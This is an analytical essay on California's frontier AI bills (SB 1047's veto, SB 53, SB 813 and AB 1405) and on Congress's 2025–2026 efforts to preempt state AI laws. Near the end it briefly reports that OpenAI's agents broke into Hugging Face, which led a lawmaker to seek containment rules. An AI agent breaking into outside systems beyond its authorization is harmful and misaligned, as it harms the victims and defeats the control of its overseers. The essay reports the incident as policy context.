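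Startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify, organized early against SB 1047. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, reported that more than 140 startups led by the investor Y Combinator had signed a letter opposing it. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing their models to avoid liability, leaving smaller firms with nothing to build on.

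Wiener responded by adding the $100 million test to a threshold that had been based only on computing power. He said he was not trying to cover startups, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes how he also exempted openly licensed models from the shutdown duty before a June 18 committee hearing. Another change shifted responsibility for a modified model to whoever had modified it. In an early version, this happened once the fine-tuning used a quarter of the original computing power, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Wiener later set the threshold at $10 million, and the bill's campaign stressed in its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the figure.

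Anthropic asked for the largest set of changes. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's spending committee that it would commit to supporting the bill only if legislators made all of its amendments. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so state officials might lock the industry into rules that did not work. It said its own leaders had spent months on a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

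Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would publish a safety plan of its own design, and the state would punish it for lying about the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI developers have a duty to try to prevent such misuse because they can train models to refuse it.

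Wiener accepted part of this in August. The table compares the main requests with the bill that the legislature finally passed.

| Request | Who made it | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only models that cost over $100 million | Startups | Accepted |
| Apply the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controls | Open-source developers | Accepted |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million | Open-source developers; Anthropic | Accepted |
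| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Anthropic, among others | Accepted |
| Weigh the quality of the safety plan when judging reasonable care | Anthropic | Accepted |
| Remove a rule on uniform pricing for computing power | Anthropic | Accepted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Partly accepted: a new board and an existing agency took over some of its work |
| Let the state sue mainly after harm occurs | Anthropic | Partly accepted: court orders were still possible earlier |
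| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Anthropic | Rejected: 72 hours |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Anthropic | Rejected |
| Protect only direct employees who report problems | Anthropic | Rejected |

The most important change was that, after August, the bill no longer let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. The final text kept exceptions for imminent threats and court orders.

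The amendments did not satisfy critics outside the large companies. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance" because they appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for academics and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

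### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter. It argued that frontier models raise national security questions that federal agencies are best equipped to handle, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. It instead supported federal bills that, by its own description, backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to computing resources for research, and funded education. None of these bills put a duty on frontier developers, so leaving frontier rules to Congress meant in practice that there would be none for the time being.

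Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download, focused its objections on open-source development. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that the company shared Wiener's goals but that the bill was very hard to fix. Google sent Wiener a list of its concerns. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website opposing the bill, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto.

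The exact cost of this campaign is unknown because California requires companies to report their total lobbying payments each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but not to divide the money among the bills. The public letters are better evidence than the filings of what each company wanted.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the revised bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still objected to the audit rules and to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Unlike OpenAI, it did not favor waiting for federal legislation, because it worried that Congress would not act in time. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, said the bill was a "tough call" but supported it.

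Eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, also opposed it. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, represented Silicon Valley districts. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety an unsolved technical problem without the standards and tests the bill relied on. They thought controls on physical materials would do more to stop biological and chemical weapons. They also warned that developers would close their models and that a few large companies might come to dominate both the market and the regulators. They liked the whistleblower protections and public reporting, and noted that they had often defended California laws against federal override.

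Their objections deserve weight because they were not simply the companies' position. For example, OpenAI's letter does not mention the fear that the bill would entrench large developers. But the two efforts reinforced each other. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's earlier criticism and cited Pelosi's and the other members' opposition as further reason to oppose the bill, so objections about open research also helped a company that sells access to closed models.

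The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work underlies modern AI, supported it, as did more than 125 people from the entertainment industry. In a YouGov poll, nearly 80 percent of voters nationally were in favor (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). The poll measured which side voters took but gives little indication of how much they cared about the issue.

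### The votes and the veto message

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024 (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*). Two Assembly committees approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. The full Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15 on August 28 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Ghaffary (2024) reported the vote that day as 41 to 9, probably because Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call. The Senate agreed to the amendments by 29 to 9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

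Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine even as the bill became easier on companies, so the change probably reflects the campaign against the bill. The added opposition did not threaten the majority, but it made an override less likely. Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. Supporters had two more than needed in the Senate and five too few in the Assembly.

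Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in his message of September 29. First, he argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power ignored smaller, specialized models that could be equally dangerous, and might give the public "a false sense of security". Second, the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Third, he wrote that regulation had to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

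He also rejected several arguments against regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for enforceable consequences, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. This contradicted the central point of OpenAI's letter. In the preceding weeks he had signed 17 other AI bills, including bills on election deepfakes and watermarks.

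### How far the industry caused the veto

Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's first reason, that the bill covered too few models. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned weeks earlier of a "chilling effect" on small companies and then faulted the bill for exempting them. He thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill, and that the real causes were lobbying, worry about the industry, or Newsom's presidential ambitions. He found only one commentator, Dean Ball, who believed even part of Newsom's explanation. If Newsom had wanted the bill to cover more models, his office could have asked Wiener to widen it during the months when Wiener was accepting amendments.

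Newsom seems to have been undecided late in the process. He said in a September interview that the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. This suggests he was open to persuasion by whoever could reach him, and large companies and members of Congress can do that more easily than youth groups. He also had reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. In August the state signed an agreement with Nvidia, which the public broadcaster KQED mentioned when it asked how much appetite he had to regulate AI.

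None of this proves that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who wants those companies to stay might veto the bill even if none of them had lobbied him. That would still be industry power, but it would come from the companies' economic weight and would not require a campaign. The companies were also divided, and Anthropic's letter gave him a respectable reason to sign.

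The law Newsom signed in 2025 is the best evidence of which objections mattered. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, applies its heaviest duties only to the largest developers, and does not distinguish between high-risk and basic uses of a model. Newsom accepted the features he had criticized most. The new law omits the ban on risky releases, the shutdown duty, the audits and the larger penalties, which would have constrained developers most. His demand for evidence is more credible, since he commissioned a group of experts and then signed a bill based on their advice.

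Industry opposition therefore explains the veto better than the objection to the threshold does. The public record does not show how much of the opposition's effect came from lobbying and how much from fear of losing the companies.

### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three experts would help California develop rules for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had opposed SB 1047 in print and ran an AI startup, World Labs, that had raised $230 million. Mowshowitz took her role as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had persuaded Newsom in the end.

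The group's report of June 17, 2025 recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it favored whistleblower protections and independent assessment of models. It also treated computing power as a usable first test of which models to regulate, though best combined with other measures. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting these recommendations.

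The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version that restored the audit duty, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. In late August Wiener was still negotiating with technology companies before a vote in the Assembly's spending committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The final bill contained no audit duty.

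In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. The legislature passed the bill with votes from both parties, and Newsom signed it on September 29. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The table compares the two bills.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | Result |
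|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Survived, with a different size test |
| Safety plan | Written before training, published, designed to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published and followed; the company decides what level of risk is acceptable | Survived, weaker |
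| Release | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a report on the model before release | Ban lost; disclosure instead |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | Lost |
| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; the company describes its use of outside evaluators | Lost |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Survived, mostly slower |
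| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Survived, narrower |
| Serious harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Survived, higher damage threshold |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent; damages | Up to $1 million for each violation | Survived, much smaller |
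| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | None | Lost |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models approves new thresholds | A state department recommends changes to the legislature | Mostly lost |
| Public computing | CalCompute | CalCompute | Survived |

The difference in penalties grows with the size of the model. For a training run that costs $1 billion, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost the developer $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the state could have collected that penalty only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, it can fine a large developer for failing to publish its plan, breaking it, or concealing an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. Small fines that a court can impose before any harm occurs may discipline a company more than a large one that it can impose only afterward or when harm is imminent,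 provided that officials find out about the violation. Without an auditor, officials depend on the company's own reports and on its employees.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

SB 53 includes three changes that Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter and Wiener rejected at the time. It adopts the 15-day deadline, drops the checks on cloud customers and limits whistleblower protection to employees. Anthropic had also proposed that a company share liability if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, but SB 53 contains no such clause. On liability, California enacted less than one of the regulated companies had offered to accept a year earlier, although injured people can still sue under the state's ordinary liability law.

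### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Both concern outside checks on AI companies, the part of SB 1047 that had twice failed to become law. The version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI systems and given some legal protection to developers who volunteered for certification. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 to create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

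As introduced, neither bill required frontier developers to hire an auditor. Both addressed the shortage of qualified auditors, a practical obstacle that the Assembly committee had raised over SB 53. A supervised profession would make it easier for a legislature to require audits later. The companies may also prefer voluntary certification because it weakens the case for a requirement, and legal protection can be worth more to a developer than a certificate costs.

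OpenAI at least changed its tactics. In 2024 it argued that rules for frontier AI should be federal, and two years later it backed two California laws. It may have come to see state laws as unavoidable and wanted a say in them, or it may have supported these two because they required little of it. Its support fits either explanation, so a bill's content is better evidence of leverage than its list of supporters.

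### Two readings of the case

The veto can be read as support for the closing-window argument. One governor blocked a bill that had majorities in both chambers, the backing of famous scientists and favorable polls, and its successor, SB 53, dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown duty and the audits. Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing what Newsom had refused to sign, so it passed partly because it required less. California had no law on catastrophic risks from frontier models until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and companies released several generations of models in the meantime.

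The other reading starts from how quickly the bill returned. Most of the Washington disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues followed had seen no change after two years, but Wiener had a law one year after the veto. It covers the large developers that SB 1047 was aimed at, and further laws followed a year later with the support of a former opponent. In November 2026 San Francisco voters elected him to the House seat that Pelosi was leaving, regardless of what outside groups spent for or against him. Voters had many other reasons to choose him, and a heavily Democratic city is an easy place for a politician who wrote AI rules to survive, so his victory is weak evidence that the bill helped him. It does show that the bill did not end his career.

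The quick return counts against Persistence, at least for disclosure rules. It does not settle whether leverage rose or fell, because the two bills had different requirements. The veto shows that leverage in 2024 was not enough to enact SB 1047, but not how far short it fell. Newsom might have signed a disclosure law that year if Wiener had sent him one. SB 53 shows that leverage in 2025 was enough for disclosure and incident reports, and perhaps for more. With only an upper limit for 2024 and a lower limit for 2025, leverage could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. Another bill with mandatory audits and a standard for release would be a clearer test, though a different governor would decide whether to sign it, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

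## Preemption by Congress: the 2025 moratorium and the bills of 2026

Congress can override state AI laws, including California's laws on frontier AI, and technology companies and their allies have pressed it to do so since May 2025. Their proposals differ mainly in how much authority they would leave to the states and what federal rules would replace the state ones.

Ceiling preemption is federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules. Under a 1976 law on medical devices, for example, states generally may not add safety requirements to the federal ones. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state rules standing. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and many states require employers to pay more. A moratorium bans states from enforcing or passing laws on a subject for a fixed number of years. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on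 new state taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

A federal ceiling on state laws threatens safeguards more than any single veto does. Suppose ten states each have an independent 20 percent chance of passing an audit law in a given year. The chance that at least one passes it is about 89 percent (1 minus 0.8 to the tenth power), so an industry that fights state by state will probably lose somewhere. A federal ceiling would cut that chance to zero, and only another federal law could lift the ceiling. If AI companies are gaining the power to block safeguards, winning a ceiling would be the most valuable use of that power.

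The test is lopsided, however, because companies that want a ceiling are the side that has to pass a law. Their success would be strong evidence for the closing-window argument, but their failure is weaker evidence against it.

### The ten-year clause

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to the reconciliation bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The clause exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it created no federal safeguards to replace the state rules. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Members were voting mainly on taxes and Medicaid, so the result doesn't show how many wanted the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the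 bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband grants so that it could get past the Byrd rule. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. The existing broadband program was worth $42.5 billion, but Cruz's later drafts tied the condition to $500 million in new money. An equal split would have given each state $10 million, which California could easily have refused. Opponents feared that the wording would still let federal officials withhold a state's share of the larger program.

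Cruz had the support of House Republican leaders, the White House adviser David Sacks, large technology companies and venture investors. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans as opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the clause in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same in June. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media and Republican senators including Josh Hawley of Missouri also campaigned against it.

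Few of these opponents were thinking of frontier models. Governors wanted to keep their own authority, parents' groups cared about chatbots and deepfakes, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a 2024 state law against AI copies of their voices. Their opposition still helped protect bills like California's SB 53, which was then before the legislature, though some of them had never heard of those bills.

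Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, reached a compromise with Cruz on June 29 that cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said companies would use that phrase to challenge the exempt laws in court. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and offered an amendment to strip the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 before dawn on July 1, during the vote-arama. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

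Cruz himself voted to remove the clause. With 53 seats, Republicans could lose three votes and still win, since the vice president breaks ties. Blackburn and Hawley were opposed and others were wavering, so Cruz could no longer count on a majority. Party leaders wanted to finish the tax bill by July 4, and defending the clause would have put their colleagues on record against governors and parents without saving it. Cruz blamed outside interest groups for the collapse of the deal.

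### What the 99 to 1 vote measures

The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Suppose that 49 Republicans would have accepted the clause and the other four would have joined Democrats in opposing it. If everyone had voted sincerely, it would have failed by 51 to 49. But once those 49 knew they would lose, they would have had no reason to defend it, and the vote would have been lopsided.

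Cruz's and Blackburn's next moves fit this reading. According to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Cruz said in September 2025 that the idea was "not at all dead". Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption. Blackburn's amendment had killed the moratorium, but she had objected to what the clause gave up rather than to preemption itself, and the following March she proposed a federal override of her own.

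Still, the vote is good evidence against a strong form of the Blocking premise, in which companies can get whatever they pay for. The industry's allies could not assemble 50 votes, even though reconciliation had spared them the 60-vote threshold and the party friendlier to the industry controlled the Senate. Once the moratorium was clearly lost, only one senator voted for it. But the vote is not evidence that the same Senate would have passed a safeguard, since it only left the states' laws in place and added no new duty on any developer.

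### The defense bill and the White House framework

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). House Republican leaders then looked for a way to put an override into the annual defense bill. On November 19, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, issued an alert, *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), to reassemble the coalition of the summer. The group's director, Sacha Haworth, argued that nothing fundamental had changed since the Senate vote.

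The leaders left the override out of the final text in December. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second failed attempt. This attempt is harder to interpret than the first because nobody voted on it. The defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have held it up, and its managers were reluctant to risk military pay over a dispute about AI. Butler gave another reason, that the proposals in circulation overlapped and set no single standard.

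Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws on December 11, and on March 20, 2026 the White House published a framework for the law it wanted from Congress. As Lennett (2026) describes it in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, the framework called for protections for children, consumers and people whose voice or likeness AI might copy, and opposed any new federal body to make rules for AI. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but let states keep their generally applicable laws, zoning powers and rules for their own use of AI. Blackburn's bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combined an override with protections for what she called children, creators, conservatives and communities.

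These exemptions address the concerns of the groups that had defeated the moratorium. Parents would keep their child-safety laws, musicians would get federal protection for their voices, and towns could still refuse a data center. Rules for frontier developers had no similar group behind them, and a law along these lines would have preempted them with little in return. EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) welcomed it.

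Jung, of TechFreedom, a think tank sympathetic to the industry, concluded that preemption would need a compromise between the parties even though Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency. The filibuster made compromise almost necessary, because Republicans had too few Senate seats to end one alone. The next proposal came from one Republican and one Democrat.

### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and left states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

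Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal requirements for developers in exchange for the freeze on state regulation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks of each new model before release and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and each violation could have cost $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported these terms and noted that the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

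Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could displace all three. The draft would also have ended AB 2013, California's law on training data.

Most reactions to the draft were hostile. Two software trade groups supported it, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the override, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The co-chairs of House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of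 state law into a federal ceiling. His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected companies to use the clause in court against state measures it was not meant to affect.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override state law so broadly.

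The three-year expiry date would have protected the states, because supporters of preemption would have had to win again in Congress under rules that favor their opponents. But the internet tax ban also began with a three-year limit, and Congress kept renewing it because companies and their customers had come to expect it. By 2029 the frontier developers would have had good reason to ask Congress to renew the freeze without the audits.

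### The FRONTIER Act

In response to the criticism, the sponsors rewrote the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five co-sponsors, giving it three sponsors from each party. The bill imposes greater duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
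| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass an independent compliance audit every year; report risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending within three years | Give a licensed verification organization continuing access, so that it can judge whether safety measures are adequate |

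A compliance auditor would check whether the company follows its plan. The verification organization would have the harder job of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue a first order based on a preliminary judgment, and that order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

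On a scale from publishing documents to needing permission for a release, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much stricter than SB 53. It is also stricter in some ways than SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous model. But the bill would limit the government too. Under Section 8, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After officials halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable in June, a developer might value a procedure with deadlines and a judge.

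Under Section 9, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois as the targets.

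The July bill therefore overrides far fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date. Keith reported that at a Washington panel on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI", but that limit is in the June draft. Under the July bill, a state that wanted its audit law back would need Congress to pass a law repealing the ban.

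Some of the wording would also invite lawsuits. Section 9 does not define "new", so California could argue that duties it enacted in 2025 are not new, although the word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary weigh against that reading. The bill ties catastrophic risk to models above the 10^26 threshold, but its clause on incident reporting covers safety incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. A court could read that clause as barring states from requiring incident reports from developers whose models are too small for the federal duty, in which case nobody would collect those reports.

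The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation, but lowering it would take an act of Congress. Barnett's lowest estimate is that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and its developer would have no obligations to the government for training it. A state could respond in one legislative session, but only if the federal law left it the authority to do so.

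The narrower override changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, now backed the bill, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement copied by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

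### One national rule or fifty state ones

Companies argue that they sell the same product in every state and cannot build it fifty ways. For example, Schruers told the December panel that some states make websites verify a user's age, while others restrict collection of the personal data needed to do so. He also warned that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

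CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, assuming firms would adopt AI faster and become more productive without state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that these assumptions are CCIA's own and that the figure is not an independent estimate.

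Federal taxes take about 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output over ten years, or about 1 percent of the economy every year. State AI laws would have to be reducing national output by that much for the estimate to hold. CCIA's analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but legislatures enacted only 131 of them, about one in nine, and businesses have to comply only with those.

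The estimate also concerns the override of state AI laws in general, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in place. It preserves state rules on age verification, so it would not resolve the conflict that Schruers described. It would also do little for small firms, because the three state laws it targets put their main duties on the largest developers. The patchwork argument is strongest against broad laws on the use of AI, such as the one Connecticut enacted in 2026 after CCIA asked the governor to veto it, and weakest on frontier safety, where few companies are involved and the state laws are similar. Fiefia's Utah bill, for example, used the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue line and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as SB 53.

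The sponsors also make a better argument for a federal rule on catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone build a weapon endangers people in every state, and a state agency has little access to classified information about such threats. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that the window to get AI policy right "is closing", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. He was using the closing-window argument to support a bill that would override state safeguards, which is consistent if he thinks that Congress can pass a strong federal law now and may not be able to later.

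In their reply, the states accept that some risks are national. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress on November 22 for a framework in which the federal government oversees national and international risks and states keep authority over how people use AI in the areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia made nearly the same distinction. A ceiling limited to catastrophic risk would respect that division, so state officials as a group may oppose the FRONTIER Act less strongly than they opposed the moratorium.

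Their other argument, which also applies to frontier safety, is that states have acted while Congress has not, and that states can correct a rule sooner. Butler proposes that Congress find the strongest state protections, match them in federal law, and let courts settle direct conflicts one by one. Companies would then have a common standard in practice, because states would have little reason to write their own laws if the federal one were as good. Compared with preemption, companies would lose only the guarantee that no state could go further.

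### The November rewrite

After the election, Trahan proposed dropping that guarantee. On November 19 she released a new outline of the bill with floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

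A federal floor is easy to apply to a single number. If the federal law allowed 15 days to report an incident, a state could keep a 72-hour rule but not a 30-day rule. A floor is harder to apply to a whole state statute that is stricter than the federal law on reporting but does not require audits. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". If Congress does not specify the test, judges will have to, and companies can afford to litigate the question often. Trahan had not published the bill's full text by the end of November.

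The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal duties on developers in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws for 10 years | None | Passed the House inside a larger bill |
| Senate clause and compromise, June 2025 | The same, as a condition on broadband money; then 5 years with exemptions | None | Senate struck it, 99 to 1 |
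| Defense bill, late 2025 | An override, never put to a vote | Unsettled | Leaders left it out |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that "impose undue burdens" | Mainly protections for children, creators and consumers | Proposal to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development for 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Rewritten |
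| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three kinds of catastrophic-risk rule, with no end date | Safety plans, annual audits, outside verification, emergency orders | In committee |
| Trahan outline, November 2026 | Only weaker rules | The same, with more reporting and audits | No full text |

In May 2025 the industry's allies asked for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules and offered nothing in return. By the following summer, a bill with Republican sponsors paired a narrow override of state law with audits and a federal power to suspend models. The conditions attached to preemption had become much stricter while the companies' lobbying budgets were growing. This was partly because the moratorium's defeat in the Senate meant sponsors needed Democratic votes, and partly because of events. Bullock dates a marked shift in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos,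 a model with an unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A year without such incidents could make the conditions looser again. Sponsors can also include strict terms in a bill that is far from passing, and companies would have had several more chances to weaken it.

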